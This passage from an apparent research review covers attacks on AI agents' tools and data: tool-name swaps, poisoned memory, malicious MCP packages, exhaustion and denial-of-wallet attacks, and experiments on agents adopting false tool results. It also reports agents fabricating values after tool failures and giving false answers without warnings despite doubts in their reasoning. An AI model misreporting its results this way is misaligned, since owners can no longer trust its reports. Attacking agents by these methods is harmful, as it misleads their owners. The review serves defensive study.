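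Lee and colleagues measured data theft, and their agents completed only 17% to 18% of tasks under these attacks because the fake tool usually halted the work at its first step. An owner would soon notice such failures. But they attribute the low completion rate to how they built the fake tool. An attacker who knew the format of the real tool's replies could return normal-looking results and let the work continue. In the water example, the agent would call "get_stock", receive a believable number and place its order.

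The swap itself has a fairly simple remedy. Lee and colleagues tied each tool's name to the web origin that registered it and refused the same name from any other origin, which cut the success rate to 0%. They tested this on a stand-in for the browser feature because native support was not yet widely available. The remedy does not protect against a genuine source that has been compromised.

### False values in memory

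A single false count does limited damage. If the feed wrongly shows 274 units on Tuesday, the agent orders nothing. On Wednesday the feed shows the true count and the agent orders 200 units, but the shelves still run short on Saturday because the agent didn't order on Tuesday.

Memory can make the error last much longer. Suppose false sales figures lead the agent to estimate that customers take 80 units a day, and it saves that estimate. After the owner discovers the compromise and repairs the feed, every new count is true, but the agent still reads "80 a day" from its notes and keeps its target at 474 units. That is less than the 500 units that customers take in an average five days, so the warehouse would run short on about 72% of days, up from 5%.

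Yang and colleagues distinguish manipulation within a session, which usually ends when the session is reset, from manipulation across sessions, which works through stored memory or documents. Zhao and colleagues note that even within a session, a false result stays in the context after the tool call and can influence later turns.

An attacker can plant a false memory without access to the agent's memory store. In the warehouse example, the agent wrote the bad estimate itself after reading false data. Yang and colleagues also describe an attack called MINJA, which plants false records by sending the agent ordinary-looking queries. It succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. In another experiment they cite, altering 0.1% of a document collection let an attacker control the answers to chosen questions 70% of the time. That experiment dates from 2024, and current systems may be more resistant.

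Removing the compromised tool leaves these entries in place. To clean them up, the owner has to know which ones came from the bad feed, and an entry containing only "80 a day" doesn't show its source.

### Incidents so far

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was postmark-mcp, according to The Hacker News (2025). This package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, copied a genuine tool that lets agents send email through the company Postmark. The attacker built trust over 15 versions, according to Postmark's *Security Alert*. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server.

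This was theft rather than data manipulation or denial of service, because the tool did send the emails and the agent received accurate reports of success. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not affect copies already installed.

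Most attacks since then have also aimed at theft. In early 2026, 19 npm packages with names similar to those of popular packages spread a worm that stole passwords and access keys, according to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*. Endor Labs found that the worm also installed a rogue MCP server in coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, and used prompt injection against them. In June, a package posed as the official connector for Postgres, a widely used database. This is the closest of these cases to a stock feed, because a company might well keep its stock counts in Postgres. But OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes code that ran on installation and sent out details of the machine, and doesn't mention altered query results.

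In September 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents. Part of their code ran whenever an agent recalled a memory, so it was well placed to alter memories. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports stolen credentials but no altered memories.

One case did involve false results. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Elastic exposed "Apex", a fake start-up programme aimed at cryptocurrency companies. It offered 18 security audit tools, all of which "return fabricated findings", according to Elastic, as quoted in KIberblick's *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (2026). A developer who relied on such an audit could have released unsafe code. However, nobody had taken over a working feed and begun to falsify it, and the fake audits look like bait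 for a campaign to steal data and cryptocurrency.

A second Apex package routed all of an agent's requests to its language model through the attackers' server and permanently added their MCP server to the agent's settings. The attackers could then have changed any stock count or forecast on its way to the model. They reportedly used the package to collect prompts, files and tool results, and to load more malware.

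None of these reports describes an attacker cutting off an agent's data. They are weak evidence of how often attackers falsify data, because theft is easier to discover. Stolen data has to travel to an outside address, which investigators can find in the code or the traffic, while a false count sends nothing out and looks like a scanning mistake. Theft also appeals to more attackers, because passwords are worth money whoever they belong to, while a false count of bottled water benefits only someone with a stake in that warehouse's orders. Falsified feeds may therefore be rare, or they may be going unnoticed, and the known incidents don't show which.

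## How readily agents accept false results

In experiments, agents often accept a plausible false value from a tool, even when they could have found the right one without it. Researchers test this by putting a program between an agent and an accurate tool and changing the results on the way. These experiments are better evidence than the incidents so far, which don't show what an agent does when a feed it relies on starts giving false data.

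### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search, a sub-agent (a second model that does part of the work and reports back) and a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who reviewed attacks in *SoK*.)

The web search test used 418 factual questions. The agent chose its own search terms, but before it saw the results, another model rewrote them to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. An agent looking for the German chancellor's name would read that it was Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. The rewriting removed the right answer from every result, including those of later searches, so an agent couldn't correct itself by searching again.

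The sub-agent summarised scientific papers and novels, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary. The agent never saw the original documents. The code test used 300 arithmetic problems. A program multiplied or divided the executor's output by a factor of up to 2, and flipped its sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer uses the false content, out of those in which that content reached the agent. The override rate is the same share, but only for items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two tries out of three. The second measure is needed because an agent that repeats a false search result about something it never knew hasn't done anything unreasonable. The averages for the 14 models were:

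| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search results. GPT-5.4 nano adopted false search results (83.4%) and false code results (60.4%) at the highest rates, although it solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems on its own. Larger models generally adopted fewer false results.

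The 35.5% adoption rate for arithmetic probably understates the risk from a well-chosen number, because it includes results whose sign was flipped. An attacker who falsifies a stock count, for example, is unlikely to make it negative. Agents adopted 14.7% of the corrupted results with a flipped sign and 56.3% of those with the sign unchanged.

Agents in the search test accepted cruder falsehoods less often. They adopted 12.6% of answers that belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, and 36.9% of invented names and absurd numbers.

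Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four more capable models, using 90 of the questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they still adopted 33.3% to 40.0% of the false answers (the override rate). Each model was tested on each question only once, so the margins of error are wide (13.6% to 54.5% for Sonnet 5's override rate). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. Still, the results give little reason to think that capability alone had solved the problem by mid-2026.

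Errors from several tools can combine. In another test, six models had to look up a literary fact, match it to a number in a table and do a calculation with that number. When they used search and code, accuracy fell from 98.4% with true results to 19.8% when both results were false. When they used the sub-agent and code, it fell from 98.8% to 26.2%. The water agent's order similarly depends on both a count and a forecast.

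Part of the effect seems to come simply from using a tool. When the user supplied the same wrong number in the question, six models adopted it 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when the code executor returned it. But the executor's prompt also instructed the model to use the tool, so the two conditions differ in more than the source of the number. The source made little difference for web search, where the models adopted 77.4% of false passages from the user and 75.4% of those from the tool.

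### Doubts that don't reach the answer

An agent can notice that something is wrong and still pass on the false value. Two of the Qwen models expose their full reasoning, so Yang and colleagues could read what these models wrote before adopting a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict or something suspicious in 87.9% of those cases for one model and 96.0% for the other. These figures include remarks about rounding and formatting, so they somewhat overstate the doubts about the number itself. But in 73.0% and 64.2% of cases, respectively, the reasoning contained the correct value and the final answer still gave the false one.

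In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that used false content carried a warning. Muse Glimmer gave over half of those warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%. An owner who reads only the agent's final answers would therefore see few signs that the content was false.

Other experiments have found similar gaps between judging and acting. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop using a source after judging it useless. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents in six simulated operational domains and found that they may go on acting when the decisive evidence is missing. In the same tests, a conflicting claim from the requester affected them more than missing evidence did.

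Agents can also reject a false result without reporting it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes agents that receive a corrupted result from a calculator, such as 29 instead of 30, and carry on with 30. The answer is right, but nobody learns that the calculator is broken. That is still a problem for the owner, because the agent may not be able to correct the next error.

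### Trying to make agents more sceptical

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce adoption by changing the agent's instructions, labelling the tool's results, training the model further and altering its internal state. The table gives each method's effect in the search test, in percentage points. The figures for instructions and labels are averages over six models, with a range where several labels were tested.

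| Intervention | Change in adoption of false results | Change in accuracy with true results |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to compare results with prior knowledge | −5.3 | −3.3 |
| Instruction to run a different search when results conflict with prior knowledge | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Instruction to tell the user about conflicts | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| Label naming a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) | −3.0 to −1.7 | not measured |
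| Numerical reliability label (0.10 to 0.95) | −2.5 to −0.4 | not measured |
| Label "low" reliability | −4.0 | not measured |
| Label "high" reliability | +0.7 | not measured |
| Training on successful runs (three models) | −6.1 to +12.1 | −11.0 to −1.2 |
| The same, plus runs that resisted false results | −4.5 to +9.7 | −8.9 to −2.2 |
| Training to prefer resisting over adopting (three models) | −4.8 to −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.2 |
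| Training that rewards correct answers (three models) | −2.5 to +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.2 |
| Training to imitate a teacher model (three versions of one model) | +1.5 to +3.1 | −34.5 to −20.1 |

Adoption started at about 75% for the six models, so none of these instructions comes close to fixing the problem. The instruction to run another check seems to offer the best trade-off, because it barely reduced accuracy when the results were true. It lowered adoption by 9.8 points in the code test and by 4.0 points with the sub-agent. The instruction to compare results with prior knowledge lowered adoption by 9.0 points in the code test and 9.8 points with the sub-agent, but it can make a model reject good data. It reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy on true search results from 90.7% to 71.5%. Telling the model to disclose conflicts changed adoption by less than two points with either the code tool or the sub-agent.

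The labels worked only when the prompt also told the model to consider them. Even then, the name of the source made little difference. "Reuters" lowered adoption by 1.8 points and "Reddit" by 2.2. An attacker who controls the tool can also set its reliability label to "high".

Steering, or altering the model's internal state, relies on a difference in the model's internal activity after true and false results. A simple classifier that read this activity just after a calculation result arrived could tell false results from true ones almost perfectly (0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), even in runs where the model accepted both. The researchers then pushed the model's activity in the direction associated with false results. A gentle push lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its correct answers when given false results from 23% to 29%.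 A strong push cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with true results fell from 100% to 10%. Two other models adopted slightly fewer false results under a gentle push, but one of them, Gemma-4-31B, also gave fewer correct answers. The classifier probably works because the model can do some of the arithmetic itself, which it can't do for a result such as a stock count.

Forcing an agent to check a result can work far better when the agent has the means to do so. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, corrupted at most one tool result in each of 31 maths problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the program sent every first answer back with a request to review it, both models returned to 100%. When a checking tool was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, mainly because the models seldom called it (26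 times in 109 cases). The compulsory review led each model to reject one true result in 31, but this did not change any final answers.

The researchers acknowledge that these conditions are very favourable. The problems are easy to solve mentally, and the corruption occurred only once. In 11 of the 55 reviewed cases, the model got the true value by repeating the same call, but a compromised stock feed would return 274 again.

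*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) also found that a separate check did more than instructions. Liu and Gao gave models code and notes from an analysis program, some of them false, and asked the models to look for security flaws. The most promising instruction failed when they retested it on new examples. Checking each note against the code in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false reassurance. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Here too, the checker could see the code that the notes described.

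### When a false feed is worse than none

All of these tests compare false results with true ones. For someone deciding whether to cut off a suspicious feed, it is more useful to compare false results with no results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did this by varying only whether a tool call returned true evidence, misleading evidence or none, keeping the agent's prompt, tools and eight-step limit the same. Without evidence, the agent had to rely on what it had learned in training.

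Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Other tests used FEVER, where the agent must verify a claim, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both scored by the percentage correct.

| Task and model | True results | No results | Misleading results |
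|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading results were worse than no results in every case. All three models date from 2024, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current agents.

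The lowest scores partly reflect how an agent copes with useless results. In the main HotpotQA test, the misleading results were passages from the wrong pages, with no planted false answers. GPT-4o took 7.81 of its 8 steps on average, which suggests that it kept searching for something useful until it ran out of steps. In FEVER, which has three possible verdicts, random guessing would score about 33%, so a score of 11% probably means that many runs ended without any verdict.

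The calculator test is smaller, with 100 problems, but it more closely resembles a false data feed. The tool shifted whole-number results by about 10% and gave the same wrong value each time the agent repeated a calculation. Qwen2.5-7B solved 52% of the problems without a calculator and 14% with the false one.

A false result can do more harm than a missing one because the agent uses it instead of a fallback. Suppose the stock feed starts reporting 100 units more than are in stock each day. The water agent skips one order of 100, then orders as usual and stays 100 units short of its target. An agent that knew it had no count could order the average of 100 every morning. Its stock would drift as demand varied, but the typical error after $n$ days would be $20\sqrt{n}$ units, which takes 25 days to reach 100. Until then, the agent without a feed would usually be closer to its target.

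This depends on the agent detecting that it has no data and using a sensible fallback, which it may not do. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10% to 25% of cases where a tool had failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one.

An agent can recover from much of the damage caused by a false result if it gets true results in time. When only the first search returned a misleading page and later searches worked normally, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored when every result was true. GPT-4o handled a single bad result better than Qwen2.5-7B, but did far worse when the bad results continued. An agent taking a quiz can keep searching before it answers, but a true count the next morning comes too late for the water agent.

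Zhang and colleagues also tried to restore the agents' performance under persistent corruption. Warning the agents that the tool might be unreliable raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. A filter that ran each query twice and rejected inconsistent results raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by up to 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8. The gains on Qwen2.5-7B were small even though the filter let no corrupted result through, because after rejecting a result the agent had only its own knowledge to use, which wasn't enough for many questions. A detector of false data can't help much if the agent has a poor fallback, meaning whatever it relies on when a feed is missing or rejected.

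### Is it wrong to defer to a tool?

One might object that the agents in these tests are right to accept what their tools return. People give an agent tools to provide information it lacks, and most tools are right most of the time. A language model has no other way to find out how many bottles are in a particular warehouse this morning, so an agent that second-guessed the stock feed would usually make worse decisions.

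The figures from Zhang and colleagues support this more than one might expect. Let $T$, $N$ and $F$ be an agent's scores with true, no and false results, and let $q$ be the share of tasks in which the results are false. An agent that always trusts the tool then does better on average than one without it as long as

$$(1-q)\,T + q\,F > N, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{T-N}{T-F}$$

For the calculator, the limit is $(83-52)/(83-14)$, or about 45%, so it would have to give false results on nearly half of the problems before the agent was better off without it. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the limit is about 21%. For a stock count, where the agent has very little information without the feed, $N$ would often be low and the limit higher still.

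*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), a study of deference to graph neural networks, gives mixed evidence. These are models trained on networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Wang and Vemuri gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B one of these models as a tool and asked it to sort scientific papers into 40 subjects. The tool was fallible, but nobody had attacked it. The agent gave the same answer as the tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, even in a group of papers where the tool was right only 30% of the time. The tool also offered a separate score warning that its prediction might be wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent made only one call, so it never combined the prediction with the warning. The prompt told it to consult its tools, but not to accept whatever they returned.

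Wang and Vemuri found that larger models deferred to the tool more often. A model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with it 60% of the time, and one with 7 billion agreed 98% of the time. However, all of these models are small and old, and two from other families agreed only 53% and 60% of the time.

Those two models also did worse as a result, getting 32% and 36% of the papers right, while the tool alone got 49%. Qwen2.5-7B could have gained from ignoring the tool in the right cases, but its unaided answers were much less accurate than the tool's in every group. A simple rule for when to switch to a different source raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in one group but lowered it in the other two, so there was no overall gain. General scepticism was therefore no better than deference. An agent would have to know when to be sceptical, and most of the information needed for that seemed to be missing.

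The objection is right about the default, but averages don't reflect an attacker's ability to choose the timing. The override rates also show agents giving up answers they already had, which a lack of prior knowledge can't explain.

The water agent also has some information about today's stock. If it has a record of yesterday's count, 174, and of the 100 units that have arrived since, a count of 274 would mean that nobody bought any water yesterday, and zero sales is five standard deviations below average demand. An agent that compared the two counts would therefore have reason to doubt such a jump, though an attacker could avoid one by raising the count a little each day.

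### From factual questions to live feeds

Most of these experiments use questions with settled answers, which a model may have learned in training. Live feeds carry values that it can't have learned, and the evidence suggests that agents more readily accept false values from them. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, adoption was 59.7% for facts that never change, 66.1% for those that change slowly and 76.6% for those that change fast. Some of that rise may be because many of the false answers had once been correct, so a model with old training data may have learned them as true. For summaries of scientific papers, adoption was 24.0% when the paper came out before the models' training data ended and 55.4% when it came out afterwards.

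The highest rate came from a test in which agents answered questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. When the sub-agent's report contained one decisive false sentence, seven models adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time. The water agent also has no source except the feed. If a false count is plausible and nothing else contradicts it, an adoption rate close to 100% seems a better guess than the 68.0% for web search.

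The agents in *When Tools Silently Lie* resemble the warehouse case even more closely. They answered questions about small tables of sales, inventory and other business data, whose values no model could know beforehand. With true results, agents running on a GPT model got 92% to 99% of 118 tasks right, depending on the software framework. Corrupting the results lowered that by 26 to 39 percentage points, even though the false value never reached the agent in 14% to 26% of runs. On the numerical tasks in one framework, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 68% right under corruption, compared with 32% for GPT-5.4 mini.

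In that benchmark the source tables stayed intact, so an agent could often recover by looking again. In a further experiment, agents started from false evidence and then received new data. When the new data was clean, agents that tried again were right in 48 of 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48. When the new data was also false, both were right in 0 of 48. An agent that re-reads a compromised feed gets false data again, so cross-checking needs a source that the attacker doesn't control.

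Agents may also accept a false value more readily when it is reassuring than when it is alarming. Liu and Gao found that false reassurances, such as a note that a safety check exists when it doesn't, lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. An overstated stock count is also reassuring, since it implies that the agent need not order anything. Nobody has tested whether the pattern carries over to feeds, but if it does, an agent would be more likely to question a count that shows empty shelves than one that shows full ones.

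## When data is late, partial or missing

An attacker may be able to spoil an order by withholding the count from the agent rather than falsifying it, and encryption doesn't prevent this. The harm depends on how quickly the agent's last good data goes out of date and whether the agent detects that anything is missing.

### Four ways to withhold data

Denial of service against perception takes four main forms:

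- **Outage.** The data doesn't arrive at all. The water agent asks for the stock count and gets an error message or no reply.
- **Delay.** The data arrives too late for the decision. If a cache supplies an old copy in the meantime, the delay is hard to notice.
- **Partial result.** Some of the data is missing but the reply looks complete.
- **Exhaustion.** The attacker uses up the agent's time, computing power or money before it has read everything it needs. The stock tool might give the right count but demand so many extra steps that the agent reaches its spending limit before it gets to the forecast.

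These overlap in practice. Exhaustion often causes a delay, and an agent that stops waiting after a minute treats any longer delay as an outage.

"Denial of service" can also mean using an agent to flood someone else. If a hidden instruction made the water agent send a supplier's website thousands of requests an hour, the supplier would be the victim. This would misuse the agent's tools rather than attack its perception, and its picture of the warehouse could still be accurate. But an attacker who floods a forecasting company's servers causes an outage for every agent that relies on its forecasts, even if the attacker doesn't know those agents exist.

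### Exhausting an agent's time and budget

Some of the malicious tools in *MalTool* stalled before replying. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built tool servers that waste an agent's time less conspicuously, by prolonging the exchange. The server withholds its answer and sends a message that the procedure needs another call. Each call must include a long stretch of useless text. After a set number of rounds, the server returns the correct answer, so the agent still completes the user's task.

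The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 464 queries from two benchmarks. They measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers bill. On one benchmark, Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per query. Under attack it wrote 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase for any model was 65-fold. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agents still finished the task in 76% to 96% of cases under attack, compared with 84% to 100% without it.

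For an agent with a deadline, the delay may matter more than the cost. At 50 tokens a second, 87 tokens take under two seconds and 57,255 take 19 minutes. A water agent that started at 7:50 would miss its 8 a.m. order, even though the count it eventually received was correct.

The attack can also delay agents that never call the malicious tool. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary work on the same hardware slowed by about half, and by 65% in the worst case.

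Automatic monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because the extra steps looked like a required part of the task. Limits on tokens or tool calls kept the cost down, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limits allowed. The tests ran in a simulator on tasks that needed only one tool, so the figures for a working business system could be quite different.

Attacks that run up a victim's bill are known as denial of wallet. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, explain why tool results are well suited to this. (Two other groups called Zhang and colleagues tested fake error messages and misleading search results.) When an agent sends its whole context with each call to the model, the owner pays for every earlier tool result again. If the opening prompt has $P$ tokens and each result has $T$, then $N$ calls process a total of

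$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

input tokens. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 2,000, ten calls come to 100,000 tokens and twenty calls to 400,000. Doubling the number of calls quadruples the input.

The attacker in this study controls only what an already approved tool returns. In the most extreme of 243 sessions, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. That number isn't comparable with the 658 above, which compares an attacked run with a normal one, because even a normal session processes many times the input of its first call if it is long. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost only $3.40, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents.

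A warehouse could absorb $3.40, but an agent that runs out of budget is a more serious problem. If the owner caps the agent at 50 cents a morning, an attacker can stop it with 50 cents' worth of padding. Zhang and colleagues point out that a budget turns a growing bill into a loss of availability. Deleting old results to save money can also make agents fail. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded only twice when the researchers deleted those results, compared with 10 or 11 times, depending on the provider, when the results were compressed.

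Few public tools guard against this. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 code repositories of MCP servers and related software and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. But they argue that such limits belong in the application running the agent, so the audit doesn't show how many agents lack protection.

An attacker can exhaust an agent without padding a tool's results. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a customer of a company that sells an agent's services. The customer supplies a tool that reports whether a background process has finished, and asks the agent to confirm this before it stops. The tool truthfully reports "pending" as long as new updates keep coming in, so the agent keeps checking. In one case, an agent that had to create a channel for a team made 200 tool calls, its limit, instead of five. The largest increase in requests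 was 94-fold. The victim is the company that pays for the model, and every attacked agent completed its original task. But a water agent told to wait until the stock system finishes updating could be kept waiting past 8 a.m. in the same way, even if every reply it received was true.

### The cost of a missing count

An outage does limited damage to the water agent if the agent knows about it. Suppose the last count arrives on Monday morning. The agent still knows how much it has ordered and that customers take an average of 100 units a day. Each morning it can estimate its stock by subtracting 100 for the day before and adding the new delivery. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error after $t$ days is again $20\sqrt{t}$ units, or 20 after one day and 40 after four.

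To keep its 95% protection against shortages, the agent needs more safety stock, the part of the order-up-to level that covers chance variation. On Friday morning, it has to allow for five days of future demand, as always, and also for the four days of demand since Monday's count. The nine daily variances of 20² = 400 add up to 3,600, so the standard deviation is 60 and the safety stock is 1.645 × 60, or about 99 units. With a fresh count it would be 74. In the notation of the order-up-to formula, the safety stock becomes

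$$z\sigma\sqrt{r+L+t}$$

A day without a count therefore adds as much uncertainty as an extra day of delivery time. The table's last column shows how often the warehouse would run short if the agent kept using its estimate but left the target at 574.

| Days since the last count | Typical error in the estimate | Safety stock for 95% protection | Risk of running short at the old target |
|---|---|---|---|
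| 0 | 0 | 74 | 5% |
| 1 | 20 | 81 | 7% |
| 4 | 40 | 99 | 11% |
| 10 | 63 | 127 | 17% |
| 20 | 89 | 165 | 23% |

With four counts missing, the owner thus either needs 25 extra units of water or faces about twice the usual risk of a shortage. A single false count can do much more harm, because the owner can lose a whole day's order.

The calculation assumes ordinary demand, but an attacker can wait for a heatwave. If customers take 130 units a day during the four blind days, the estimate is 120 units too high, which is more than the enlarged safety stock. The calculation also assumes a sensible fallback. An agent that read a missing count as zero would order 274 units on the first morning, 174 too many.

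### Processes that run away

Missing counts are tolerable because an error in the estimated stock doesn't grow on its own. If the estimate is 40 units too high today, it will still be 40 too high tomorrow, give or take a day's variation. In some other processes, errors grow while data is missing.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how often readings must arrive for an estimate to stay useful. (A Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings.) In the simplest version, a quantity $x$ changes at each step by

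$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance and $a$ is the factor by which an existing deviation grows or shrinks. Each reading arrives with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. If $a$ is greater than 1, the expected squared error of the estimate stays bounded only if

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

The average error stays bounded only if long gaps become rare faster than the error grows during them. Each missed reading multiplies the squared error by about $a^2$, so $k$ misses in a row multiply it by about $a^{2k}$. The chance of $k$ misses in a row is $(1-\lambda)^k$. Gaps of length $k$ therefore contribute about $((1-\lambda)a^2)^k$ to the average, which shrinks as $k$ grows only if $(1-\lambda)a^2 < 1$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the critical arrival rate, $1 - 1/a^2$.

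For the water stock, $a$ is 1 and the critical rate is zero, so the error stays bounded as long as counts keep arriving at any rate above zero. Even if an exact count arrived one morning in ten, the typical (root-mean-square) error would be $\sqrt{400 \times 0.9/0.1}$, or 60 units. If $a$ is below 1, as for a room that drifts back towards the temperature outside, deviations fade and the error stays bounded even with no readings.

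An agent that manages equipment may face a process with $a$ above 1, such as in some chemical reactors, where extra heat speeds up the reaction that produces it. If a deviation doubles between readings, $a$ is 2 and the critical rate is 75%. An attacker who randomly blocked 30% of the readings, leaving 70%, would make the expected squared error grow without limit. If a deviation grows by only 10% between readings, the critical rate is 17%.

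These rates aren't safe thresholds against an attacker, because Sinopoli and colleagues assume that readings go missing at random. An attacker can instead block ten in a row. If $a$ is 2, that multiplies an existing error by about 1,000, even if 99% of all readings arrive on time.

The result also assumes that the filter can detect a missing reading, so that it can rely on its own prediction and widen its margin of error. The blind water agent did the same when it raised its safety stock. The result does not show whether a language model would detect the gap.

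### What agents do when a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that involved reading files, querying databases, calling a web server and doing calculations. In each of 2,100 runs, they injected one of nine faults into a particular tool call. Some faults cleared up half the time when the agent retried, and others persisted. Every task had a second way to get the answer.

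Another model compared each final answer with the true one. It classed an answer as an honest failure if the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. Of the answers, 45.6% were correct, 37.1% were honest failures and 17.3% were fabrications. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. This range is similar to the 10% to 25% in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*.

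The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
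| File or data not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents mostly said they could not complete the task when a tool refused access, but they often answered from incomplete data when it returned only part of what they requested. One agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. Even DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four models, fabricated information in 27.2% of its runs with partial results.

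The faults in this table affected different tools and tasks, which could explain some of the gap. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which the same tool call failed at the same point and only the content of the reply changed. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained partial data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it was an error message stating that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the error message, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message doesn't help every model much.

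"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers, because an agent that adds up all the rows it receives has invented nothing. But its owner gets a wrong total with no warning, which is as harmful as an invented one. The 38.3% is also a rough figure. The fault sometimes altered numbers in a web reply instead of removing data, so part of the result concerns data manipulation. And in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault was triggered, the reply had nothing to cut or alter, so the fault changed nothing. The rate among agents that received damaged data was therefore probably higher, possibly as high as 56%.

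Agents that kept retrying a broken tool fabricated less often, although Kaynar and colleagues had expected that repeated failures might lead agents to make something up. For persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. With partial or garbled data, agents repeated the damaged call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion": the agent accepts the damaged data at first sight and builds its answer on it.

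Those 55 runs are too few to tell whether repeating the call would have helped. In this experiment, a second call to a tool with a persistent fault returned damaged data again.

The paper also concludes that the type of fault matters more than the model. The type of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication, 1.6 times as much as the model, which explains about 4%. Most of the variation must come from something else, such as the particular task or chance.

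### Instructions, reasoning and the Monitor

Kaynar and colleagues repeated the runs with three changes. The first was an honesty prompt, which told the agent to report missing data and never make up a value. The second removed the agent's step-by-step reasoning, so it chose its actions directly. The third added a stronger second model, called a Monitor, that watches the agent's work and can tell it to correct something.

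| Version | Correct, all faults | Fabrication, all faults | Fabrication, partial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| With honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Without reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
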